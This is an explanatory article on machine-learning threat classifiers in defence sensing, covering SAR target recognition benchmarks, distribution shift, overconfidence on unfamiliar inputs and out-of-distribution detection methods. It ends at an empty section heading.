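# Threat classifiers in defence systems: unfamiliar inputs and prior expectations

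## What a threat classifier does and what can mislead it

A threat classifier is a trained model that assigns a reading from a military sensor to one of a fixed list of classes, some of which are threats. The reading may be a radar echo, an infrared or camera image, or a sonar recording of a ship. The list may contain only "missile" and "not a missile", or dozens of vehicle and aircraft types. Armed forces call the general task automatic target recognition. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), dates the first such software to the 1970s.

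Classification is one step in a longer chain. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) describes the chain aboard a warship. The crew sets up its sensors, identifies and classifies unknown contacts (a contact is anything a sensor has picked up), works out what a contact intends from its movement and from intelligence, and then picks a response. Classifying a contact as a fighter aircraft does not establish whether it is about to attack, which is a judgement about intention that a single radar echo cannot settle.

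### From an echo to a label

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from many echoes as the aircraft carrying it moves. It works at night and through cloud, and it is the most studied sensor in public research on target recognition. A SAR image taken over farmland covers a wide area, nearly all of it empty. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical way to search such a scene, which Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993. A prescreening stage quickly scans the whole image, discards ground that clearly holds no target and keeps a number of small regions. A discrimination stage analyses those regions more closely and removes false alarms caused by natural clutter. Only the remaining regions go to the classification stage.

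There the software reduces each region to features, which are numbers that summarise the reading. In older systems engineers chose the features by hand: the layout of the points on an object that reflect radar most strongly, for example, or measures of its outline. In a neural network the features come out of training, and complex ones build on simple ones such as corners and contours. From the features the network computes one score for each class on the list. These scores are called logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts the whole set into numbers that behave like probabilities:

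$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $p_k$ is the probability that the formula gives to class $k$. For example, with three classes, a contact might have logits of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, totalling 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives about 84%, 11% and 4%. The label is "tank", with a stated confidence of 84%.

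The softmax probabilities always add up to one across the list, which leaves no probability for "none of these". If the object in the field is a combine harvester, the network still divides 100% among tank, truck and bus. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit in the example still gives 84%, 11% and 4%, although all three scores are now much lower. To the extent that a low logit signals a poor match, softmax discards that information.

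The label then goes to a person or to a weapon. The Patriot air-defence system shows its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for finding targets, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An icon or box shows the operator the class that scored highest. The design of the display determines whether the operator also sees that another class scored almost as high.

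In an autonomous weapon, the label leads directly to an engagement, so a false identification can kill at once. In its 2025 work on military targeting, SIPRI describes this direct link as a main difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support software, but adds that the line can blur depending on how a force deploys the system. In the 2017 survey, 50 of the 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting used target recognition to help a human decide whether to fire, and 49 could engage without a human's direct involvement. Most of those 49 protected ships, vehicles or bases against incoming projectiles, where a person would be too slow.

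### Learned models and hand-written rules

Many fielded systems that label threats contain no trained model, so they are not threat classifiers in the sense above. Their software checks each contact against rules that engineers wrote or a stored library of known signatures.

According to SIPRI, air-defence systems generally identify an incoming threat by its trajectory and velocity. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last line of defence, checks whether a contact is getting closer, whether it will hit the defended point if it stays on its predicted path, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only contacts that are heading for the defended point within a set range of speeds, and the crew can adjust the limits by hand. Larger systems also use the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and often a radio interrogation called identification friend or foe. The interrogation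 can confirm only that a contact is friendly, because one that sends no reply might be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder.

Sonar and older target seekers compare each reading with a library of stored signatures, such as the characteristic sound of a submarine or the shape and height of a tank. In the basic design, the system ignores any contact that does not match a template. Some template matchers instead pick the stored class that correlates best with the image, so, like softmax, they cannot return "none of these". A homing missile described in the 2017 survey also followed a signature that its makers had stored in advance, and it could not pick up a new one after launch.

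A learned model gets its rules from training. Engineers supply labelled examples, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. Nobody has to specify what a tank looks like, which is a great advantage when tanks appear at every angle and against every background. But nobody can read the rule from the model afterwards. If Phalanx engages the wrong contact, an investigator can find out which speed limit let it through. A neural network has no such limit to inspect, and its behaviour on an input far from its training data is hard to foresee. *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), makes a similar contrast, describing the programmed systems as largely predictable, partly because forces restrict them to particular targets and uncluttered surroundings. A predictable system can still be wrong, since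 an airliner that met all three of the Phalanx tests would meet them every time.

Defence systems now use learned models, most firmly in image analysis, though SIPRI wrote in 2017 that machine learning in weapon systems had not got beyond experimental research and was unlikely to be introduced in the near term. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven's vision models learned from millions of labelled images and that the software has more than 100,000 users. Palantir, which builds the software, maintains that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

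The picture for other uses is patchier:

- **Drone guidance.** *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) describes weapons with machine learning as reaching real combat for the first time in the war in Ukraine. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency also aims to supply the armed services with vision models for autonomous systems, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.
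- **Ships.** Researchers have published a great many learned detectors for ships in SAR images, as Zhou and colleagues document. Fielded equipment can be much simpler. One sensor on the ScanEagle drone, in SIPRI's 2017 account, told water from things that were not water and went no further.
- **Missile defence.** Here the Pentagon is still shopping. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports a request for software that turns sensor data into alerts with confidence scores, within five seconds, for human analysts or for automated systems. The request itself concedes that existing tools have trouble separating closely spaced objects and keeping their threat models current.

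Sorting systems this way involves some guesswork. SIPRI's researchers had difficulty verifying data on many systems because so little detail was public, and a system may well combine a learned model with hand-written rules that act on its output.

### Weighing the evidence

A reading from a sensor is evidence, and how much it should move anyone depends on what they had reason to believe beforehand. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two possibilities, threat and non-threat, and a reading $x$, the rule in its odds form is:

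$$\frac{P(\text{threat} \mid x)}{P(\text{non-threat} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{threat})}{P(\text{non-threat})} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{threat})}{P(x \mid \text{non-threat})}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability of each class before anyone considers the reading, and the posterior is the probability of each class afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the reading is if the contact is a threat than if it is not.

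The same track from the same radar can give very different probabilities of a missile, depending on how common missiles are relative to airliners. Suppose the track is 50 times as probable for a missile as for an airliner. If missiles and airliners are equally common, the posterior odds are 50 to 1 and the probability of a missile is about 98%. With one missile for every ten airliners, the probability is about 83%. With one for every 10,000, the odds are 50 to 10,000, or 1 to 200, and the probability is about 0.5%.

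A classifier's softmax output includes a prior, usually one that nobody chose. If a network is trained on equal numbers of missiles and airliners, and its probabilities are accurate on data of that kind, they are posteriors for a world in which half of all contacts are missiles. Missiles are a much smaller share of contacts near a busy civilian air route, so an operator who reads "missile, 98%" there is seeing too high a probability.

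Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human observers and which applies equally to machines, separates an observer's sensitivity from its criterion, which a plain count of errors does not. Suppose every contact produces some amount of evidence for "threat". Threats produce more on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the groups are, and so how well the observer can distinguish them. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before answering "threat". Suppose also that both groups follow bell curves of equal width, with the average for threats two standard deviations higher. A criterion halfway between the averages catches 84% of threats and raises a false alarm on 16% of non-threats. Lowering it by one standard deviation catches 98% of threats but raises a false alarm on 50% of non-threats. The observer is now more willing to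 call a contact a missile, but its sensitivity is unchanged, so it is no better at telling a missile from an airliner. Lowering the criterion is often right. When threats become more common, the same likelihood ratio yields higher posterior odds under Bayes' rule, so less evidence is needed to answer "threat". If the observer wrongly believes that threats are common, a lower criterion adds many false alarms and catches few additional threats.

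### What changes between training and use

A classifier's test results carry over to the field only if the field resembles the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this condition as no shift, which means that the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of the reading $X$ and the class $Y$ is the same in training and in use. An input from a different distribution than the training data is called out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar. Three kinds of change matter for threat classifiers.

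Under *covariate shift*, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. For example, a network trained on summer images of tanks may be given images of tanks under snow, or radar images taken from a steeper downward angle. Formally, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. A snow-covered tank is still a tank, and an ideal classifier would still label it as one. A trained network might not, because it may have learned to rely on a background feature that appeared with tanks in the training images but does not appear with them in winter.

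A *new class* is a kind of object that is not on the classifier's list. For example, a slow, propeller-driven attack drone is a new class for an air-defence classifier trained only on airliners, fighters and cruise missiles. Tamang and colleagues call this semantic shift and define it as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. A change in base rates also alters $P(Y \mid X)$, so it is safer to define a new class by its absence from the list. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats. A fox looks rather like a dog, and objects of a new class can likewise produce sensor readings similar to those of a known class.

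*Label shift* is a change in how common the classes are while each class looks the same, so $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed. For example, a classifier might be trained on equal numbers of missile and airliner tracks, then used in peacetime next to an international airport. The airliners there resemble those in the training data but are far more common.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why these changes call for different treatment. With covariate shift and new classes, the input is unfamiliar, so the likelihood ratio that the classifier extracts from it is no longer reliable. Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio intact, but the classifier combines it with the wrong prior.

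Each repair fixes only one of the two problems. Suppose the propeller-driven drone's track has a probability of one in a billion under "missile" and one in a trillion under "airliner". Neither class fits, yet the likelihood ratio is 1,000 to 1 in favour of "missile", which looks like overwhelming evidence. A better prior cannot help, because the ratio compares two wrong answers. A measure of how poorly the reading fits every class on the list would help. At the airport, however, every contact looks familiar, so a detector that checks contacts one at a time for strangeness has nothing to find. More training images of airliners would not correct the odds either, but someone who knows the true base rate can correct them with arithmetic.

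The two faults can also occur together. When a war begins, hostile contacts become more common, and some are weapons that nobody has recorded before. An engineer who then finds a run of wrong labels cannot tell from the error count alone which fault caused them.

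## Measuring how the classifier behaves outside its training conditions

A controlled test can measure how much unfamiliar inputs reduce a classifier's accuracy. The tester writes down the conditions the classifier is meant for, changes only one of them and measures accuracy again. If the mix of classes also stays the same, a clear drop in accuracy must come from the change in appearance rather than from the prior.

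### Writing down the conditions

Zhou and colleagues group the factors that alter a vehicle's radar image by their source. Some come from the target, such as its material, fitted equipment or the position of its moving parts. Others come from the surroundings, such as trees or camouflage, or from the sensor, such as its resolution and viewing angle. Radar is unusually sensitive to angle, because even a small turn can change which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly.

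A useful record compares the conditions in the training images with the conditions in use, and notes which of them anyone has tested. For an invented tank classifier on a radar drone, it might look like this:

| Condition | Training images | Expected in use | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar band | X | X | X |
| Angle down to the target | 15° and 17° | 15° to 45° | 15° and 30° |
| Terrain | Grassland | Grassland, woodland, towns | Grassland, woodland |
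| Season | Summer | All year | Summer |
| Vehicle variants | One T-72 | Several T-72s | One T-72 |
| Concealment | None | Nets, branches | None |

Nobody knows how the classifier performs in expected conditions of use that the test images don't cover. This one has no results for snow, towns, angles near 45°, other T-72s or vehicles under nets, so a single accuracy figure quoted by its developer describes only its performance in summer fields.

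Changing one condition at a time from a baseline keeps the number of tests manageable. Six conditions with four settings each have 4,096 combinations, but testing the baseline and each individual change takes only 19 tests. However, these tests can miss failures caused by combinations. A classifier might work in snow and at a steep angle, but fail when both occur together. Combinations that users will often encounter, such as snow and steep angles in a mountain winter, need separate tests.

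### Standard and extended conditions in MSTAR

The Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) dataset gave radar researchers a shared version of this procedure. Two US defence research bodies released it in the 1990s. Its airborne SAR images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres and show ten vehicle types, including tanks, troop carriers, a truck and a bulldozer.

Under *standard operating conditions*, the test data is close to the training data. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes these conditions as using training images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test images taken at 15°. The depression angle is the angle between the horizontal and the radar's line of sight down to the target. Under *extended operating conditions*, the test data differs more from the training data, for example through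 a much steeper angle, another version of the same vehicle, or added noise. Researchers also hide part of the vehicle or lower the image resolution.

*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compared the published results. Under standard conditions with ten classes, methods averaged 99.1% accuracy when the data held one example each of the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry vehicle. When the training and test data both held several examples of each vehicle, the average was 96.5%.

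The usual angle test has only three vehicle types, so guessing would score 33%. Methods trained at 17° averaged about 98% at 30° and 76% at 45°. The individual results in the survey average slightly lower, about 96% and 73%, mainly because one method did badly. At 45°, the best method still reached 92%, while the worst got 36%, barely better than guessing. Most methods lost almost no accuracy when the angle changed by 13° but lost more than 20 percentage points when it changed by 28°, so a claim that a classifier is "robust to viewing angle" means little without the range of angles.

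Even these results are probably too optimistic. The test images have been public for decades, so developers can tune their methods to them. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended tests, which makes papers hard to compare. Only four of the vehicle types have images at 30°, according to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023). Tests of partly hidden vehicles usually blank out some pixels, which does not closely resemble real cover such as a tree.

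MSTAR includes an object that is not one of the ten vehicles, but most researchers leave it out of their trials. As Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf point out, the published accuracy figures therefore contain no true negatives. A score of 99% measures how well a method sorts the ten known vehicles, but not how it treats an object from a new class.

A single accuracy figure also counts every mistake equally, so mistaking a T-62 tank for a T-72 lowers it as much as mistaking a truck for a T-72. A confusion matrix shows these errors separately by tabulating the true class against the predicted class. A tester needs one for each condition.

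### Changing one condition at a time on newer data

MSTAR's images come mostly from one grassland site, and recent methods score near 99% on its standard test. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), mainly at China's National University of Defense Technology, built a larger dataset to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain and collected 194,324 images. They then trained ten classification methods and tested how each handled one change in conditions at a time.

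The table gives the accuracy of SARATR-X, a large model from the same laboratory already trained on many other radar images, and the best accuracy of any of the ten methods. Guessing among 40 types would score 2.5%.

| Change | Training images | Test images | SARATR-X | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random 70% | Remaining 30% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar band | X band | Ku band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
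| Polarisation | Horizontal | Other three settings | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Direction the vehicle faces | 0° to 60° | 60° to 360° | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Terrain | Sandstone, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 19.5% | 33.6% |

Polarisation is the orientation of the radar wave, and the two bands are different ranges of radio frequency. Changing either one reduced performance modestly. Every method failed when the angle or terrain changed, and Liu and colleagues write that they have not found a good way to deal with those changes.

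The training sets differ in size, so part of each drop could reflect a shortage of data. But the angle and polarisation tests both used 24,361 training images, so the contrast between them must have another cause, probably that the polarisation test is easy. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations, and the test set is almost exactly three times the size of the training set, which suggests that it shows the same views in the other three polarisations. These repeated views also mean that the random split behind the 96.4% probably puts near-copies of many test images into the training set. Random splits of sensor data are likely to have this problem, but keeping every image from one flight on the same side of the split avoids most of it.

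The averages also don't show how quickly accuracy falls. For SARATR-X it was 58% at 30°, 41% at 45° and 21% at 60°. In the terrain tests, its accuracy was about 20% in the city and 2.7% in woodland, no better than guessing. Some of the woodland failures may have been unavoidable, since trees hid parts of the vehicles and added strong echoes of their own. But HDANet, a method that also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, scored 28% on the same images, so they contained information that SARATR-X did not use.

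### Snow, camouflage and decoys

Published figures from military use are much rarer. York (2024), in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article, repeats numbers that Bloomberg published about Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven software. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% of the time in snow.

These figures describe the software as it stood in early 2024, and they are hard to interpret. York does not give the number of images, the sensors involved or the definition of a correct answer, and there is no figure for soldiers in snow. If soldiers also dropped to, say, 50%, much of the software's fall would come from images that are hard for anyone, but if they stayed at 84%, most of it would come from the software. A test of a fielded classifier needs a human result for each condition, measured on the same images.

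Snow obscures vehicles by accident, but opponents also hide them on purpose. Camouflage is a form of covariate shift and tends to produce missed threats. A decoy is a new class built to resemble a known one, and it tends to produce false alarms.

A single accuracy figure for hidden and exposed vehicles together can be very misleading. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of exposed tanks and 40% of camouflaged ones. On a test set with one camouflaged tank in ten, it scores 89.5%. If an enemy then hides seven in ten, the score falls to 56.5%, even though the classifier's accuracy on each kind has not changed. Zhou and colleagues note that early work on radar target recognition avoided this problem by reporting detection rates for camouflaged and uncamouflaged targets separately.

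### Training on simulated images and testing on measured ones

Armed forces often lack images of the vehicles they most need to recognise. Obtaining radar images of a particular foreign tank or aircraft is nearly impossible, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024). A simulator can instead use a 3D model of the vehicle, a description of its materials and the radar's settings to calculate the image the radar would produce.

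Simulated images never quite match measured ones, differing in the ground around the vehicle, the way the vehicle reflects radar, and the grainy noise called speckle. A developer who trains a classifier on one and tests it on the other is therefore choosing to accept a covariate shift.

The accuracy lost by training on simulated images depends heavily on the simulation. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) collects earlier results. An ordinary network trained directly on simulated images reached 65% accuracy on measured ones. Researchers who combined several techniques for improving generalisation reached almost 95% on SAMPLE, a public dataset that pairs measured images of MSTAR vehicles with simulated ones. Another group trained only on images from the MOCEM simulator and reached almost 71% on MSTAR.

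The 95% is encouraging, but SAMPLE is a favourable case because researchers could measure the real vehicles that its simulated images reproduce. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) also uses simulated images from MOCEM, but they differ significantly from the real measurements, and the study found that the leading techniques had clear limits on them. A developer who models a foreign vehicle from photographs is probably closer to this second case.

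Some methods try to make simulated images look more like measured ones. One group did this with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Classifiers trained on the refined images reached almost 95% accuracy. However, *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the network could not refine vehicle classes absent from its training data. This is a serious limitation, because the reason for using a simulator is to cover vehicles that have no measured images. Training on simulated images and then fine-tuning on a small measured set has the same limitation.

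A developer can still estimate the gap for a foreign vehicle that nobody can measure by training the classifier on simulated images of a familiar vehicle, then testing it on withheld measured images of the same vehicle. The result will probably be better than the classifier's true performance on the foreign vehicle, because the developer knows the familiar one's shape and materials far more precisely.

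### What the network has learned to recognise

In a popular story that may well be false, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly in testing but fails in use. Someone then notices that the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 29* lists a version of the story as "potentially apocryphal" and links to an essay that collects many variants and calls it an urban legend.

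Radar research has better evidence of the same problem. In MSTAR, each vehicle type stood on its own patch of ground. Patches of grass differ in height, density and moisture, which all affect the radar echo from the ground (clutter). The test images show the same patches, so a network can score well by recognising the grass instead of the vehicle.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how far networks do this. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter, then replaced different combinations of these regions with faint noise and recorded the logit for the correct class each time. A region's contribution depends on which others are visible, so they used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages that contribution over every order in which the regions could appear.

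In a simplified case with two regions, suppose the logit is 0 for a blank image, 2 for clutter alone, 3 for the vehicle alone and 6 for both. Clutter raises the logit by 2 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added after the vehicle, an average of 2.5. The vehicle raises it by 3 if added first and by 4 if added after clutter, an average of 3.5. Clutter therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 6 points, or 42%.

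Test accuracy does not show which parts of an image a network relies on. Across eight networks that scored between 93% and 98% on the test images, clutter supplied between 27% and 50% of the contribution to the classification. ConvNeXt-Tiny, which had the highest test accuracy, also relied on clutter the most, with about 50% of the contribution coming from clutter and 27% from the vehicle. For the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground, one network did worse when the vehicle was visible, because the vehicle region lowered the score for the correct class.

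Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to brightness. The ratio between vehicle and ground brightness differed from class to class in the same way in training and testing. When they randomised this ratio, networks relied less on clutter, but the larger ones still used its texture.

Other experiments agree. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) summarises several of them:

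- A network that saw only clutter, with no vehicle in the image, scored over 40%. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%.
- Removing the clutter from the images cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. Masking the vehicle cut it to 27%, so losing the background was almost as damaging as losing the target.
- Replacing the clutter in the test images with clutter from elsewhere reduced accuracy to between 50% and 60%.

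The removal experiment probably overstates the problem. A network might fail on a vehicle against a blank background because the blank area is unfamiliar, not because the network relied on the grass. Swapping the clutter is a fairer test because the new images still look roughly like radar images, and the loss was still about 40 points. Most of these studies also used small networks and a single training run.

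Developers can reduce the classifier's reliance on clutter by cutting the vehicle out before training or by mixing in other backgrounds. The 2023 work on a causal interventional regularizer, a term added to training that discourages the use of background, improved accuracy on one unseen T-72 variant by about 7.5%. Developers can check for the problem with less effort by testing the classifier on images with the vehicle masked. If it does much better than guessing, it can identify the vehicle from the background, and its test score is weak evidence of how it will perform on other ground.

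### Why confidence stays high when accuracy falls

Measuring accuracy requires the true labels, which operators in the field do not have. They can see the classifier's confidence, but it often falls too little on unfamiliar inputs to be useful.

Part of the reason is that softmax has to divide 100% of the probability among the known classes. Reliance on background makes the problem worse. If a farm vehicle stands on ground that the network associates with tanks, the ground can be strong evidence for "tank" under the network's learned rule. Most modern networks also have this problem for a mathematical reason.

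Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten. The network's other operations scale the same way, except that each layer also adds fixed numbers called biases. Ignoring the biases, an input ten times as large produces logits ten times as large.

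For two classes, the softmax formula simplifies to:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

Logits of 2 and 1 differ by 1, which gives the first class a probability of 73%. Scaling the input tenfold makes them 20 and 10, so the difference becomes 10 and the confidence rises to 99.995%. The scaled input contains no new information about the object, and it is further from anything in the training data.

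The full proof has to deal with the biases. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and later return to it. As there are only finitely many, the line must eventually enter a last region and stay there. In that region the difference between two logits is

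$$z_1 - z_2 = \alpha\,(v_1 - v_2)\cdot x + (a_1 - a_2)$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the region's weights for the two classes and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are its constants. The constants stay the same size while the first term grows with $\alpha$. One class pulls ahead of the others without limit, and its confidence approaches 100%. The result holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the region.

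The theorem does not directly cover ordinary images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this limit and tested its effect on four networks. They scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a typical factor of between 1.5 and 28. When they then forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

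The theorem also does not explain a failure in snow, because snow does not change an image in the way that brightening it does. Measurements on real images are more relevant. A network trained to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of those classes, and 91% of its answers were right. On photographs of house numbers, where every possible answer was wrong, its average confidence was still 80%. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

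Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not solve the problem. Dividing 20 and 10 by ten restores the 73%, but an input ten times larger again brings back the 99.995%. Hein and colleagues had more success with a training method that penalises confident answers on noise. It lowered the same network's average confidence on noise from 82% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and on house numbers from 80% to 26%. On photographs of other everyday objects, which look much more like the training images, the average stayed at 76%. An armoured vehicle missing from a classifier's list resembles those photographs more than it resembles noise.

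## Choosing a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer who cannot rely on the classifier's confidence can add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unfamiliar an input is and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Most detectors in practical use are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained network, using numbers it already computes. A buyer can therefore add one to a contractor's classifier, but only if the contractor gives access to those numbers. Some detectors need only the logits, while others need the features in the last layer before the logits and often the training data too.

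Researchers usually compare detectors by two measures. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. A detector can have a high AUROC and still let through enough unfamiliar inputs for an operator to notice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports that a detector based on softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.91 but an FPR95 of 58%.

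### Scores from the logits

The simplest detector flags an input whose highest softmax probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this method as a baseline for others. A network that reads handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, yet the detector separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. Confidence on real digits was usually higher still, and a detector needs only the ranking to be right. The ranking gets worse as unfamiliar inputs become more like the training data. For a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blogs, which read more like newspapers.

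This method needs nothing beyond the logits and some familiar inputs for setting the threshold. Its typical failure comes from softmax, which discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level. In its simplest form, with a natural logarithm, the energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

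Large logits give low energy, which counts as familiar, and the detector flags inputs with high energy.

Suppose one contact has logits of 10, 2 and 1 for tank, truck and bus, and another has logits of 4, −4 and −5, which are the same numbers with 6 subtracted from each. The exponentials add up to about 22,037 for the first contact, with 22,026 of that from "tank", and to 54.62 for the second, with 54.60 from "tank". Both contacts are therefore labelled "tank" with a confidence of 99.95%, and no threshold on confidence can separate them. Their energies are about −10 and −4, so a threshold of −7 would accept the first contact and flag the second. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

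On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, energy had an average FPR95 of 33%, compared with 51% for softmax confidence. The advantage disappeared in a broader test. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared detectors on 44 networks that recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Across five sets of unfamiliar images, the average FPR95 was 52.7% for softmax confidence and 53.0% for energy, but results varied widely between networks. Energy lowered the figure from 46.5% to 33.7% on one vision transformer and raised it from 72% to 96% on a ResNet-50.

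One reason to expect such erratic results is that training does not directly fix the level that energy measures. Adding 6 to every logit changes the energy but leaves the softmax probabilities, and so the ordinary training loss, unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs anyway, and on many networks it evidently does, but the loss does not guarantee it. The scaling result of Hein and colleagues is also a problem for energy, because if the winning logit grows as an input moves away from the training data, the energy falls without limit and the most distant inputs look the most familiar.

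### Distances between features

Another family of detectors goes back one layer, to the features from which the network computes its logits, and measures how far a new input lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis detector summarises the training data by an average feature vector $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely features spread around those averages in each direction. For an input with features $\phi(x)$, the score is the smallest of the squared distances

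$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose there are two features, and familiar inputs have a variance around the class average of 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. An input that differs from the average by 2 in the first feature scores $2^2/4 = 1$, while one that differs by 2 in the second scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$.

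This method takes little computation. The developer passes the training data through the network once, then stores one average per class and one matrix, $\Sigma$. With 1,024 features, the matrix has about a million entries. But $\Sigma$ has no inverse if there are fewer training images than features, and its inverse is unreliable if there are only slightly more. Developers of military classifiers often have only a few hundred images, so they can easily have this problem. They can reduce the number of features or add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal entries, though both change what the detector measures.

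The method also assumes that the features of each class follow a bell curve, with the same spread for every class. Müller and Hein found that many networks violate this assumption badly. In particular, the length of the feature vector varied much more than the assumption allows, both within and between classes. On one network, inputs with short feature vectors got low scores whether they were familiar or not. Pictures with little variation, such as a plain black image, tend to produce short vectors, so the detector accepted some images that should be the easiest to reject.

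Their revision, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the matrix and the score:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2}$$

Scaling each vector to length 1 keeps only its direction, so (3, 4), which has length 5, and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). Across the 44 networks, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it was the best of all the methods compared on 30 of the networks. On a transformer called SwinV2-B, FPR95 fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. On a network of this type, the old method failed 10 of 17 simple tests with synthetic noise, and the new one failed none.

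Normalising made detection worse on three networks, two of which already had feature lengths close to what the bell curve predicts. Müller and Hein were also testing their own method, on photographs only. Some of the foreign image sets contain a few pictures of familiar classes, which inflates every method's error. The average gain was larger, at 10.9 percentage points, on a set that Müller and Hein had helped to build earlier and that contains no such pictures. Even so, the best result for any network on the five sets left 17.7% of foreign images undetected, more than one in six.

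### Deep k-nearest neighbours, step by step

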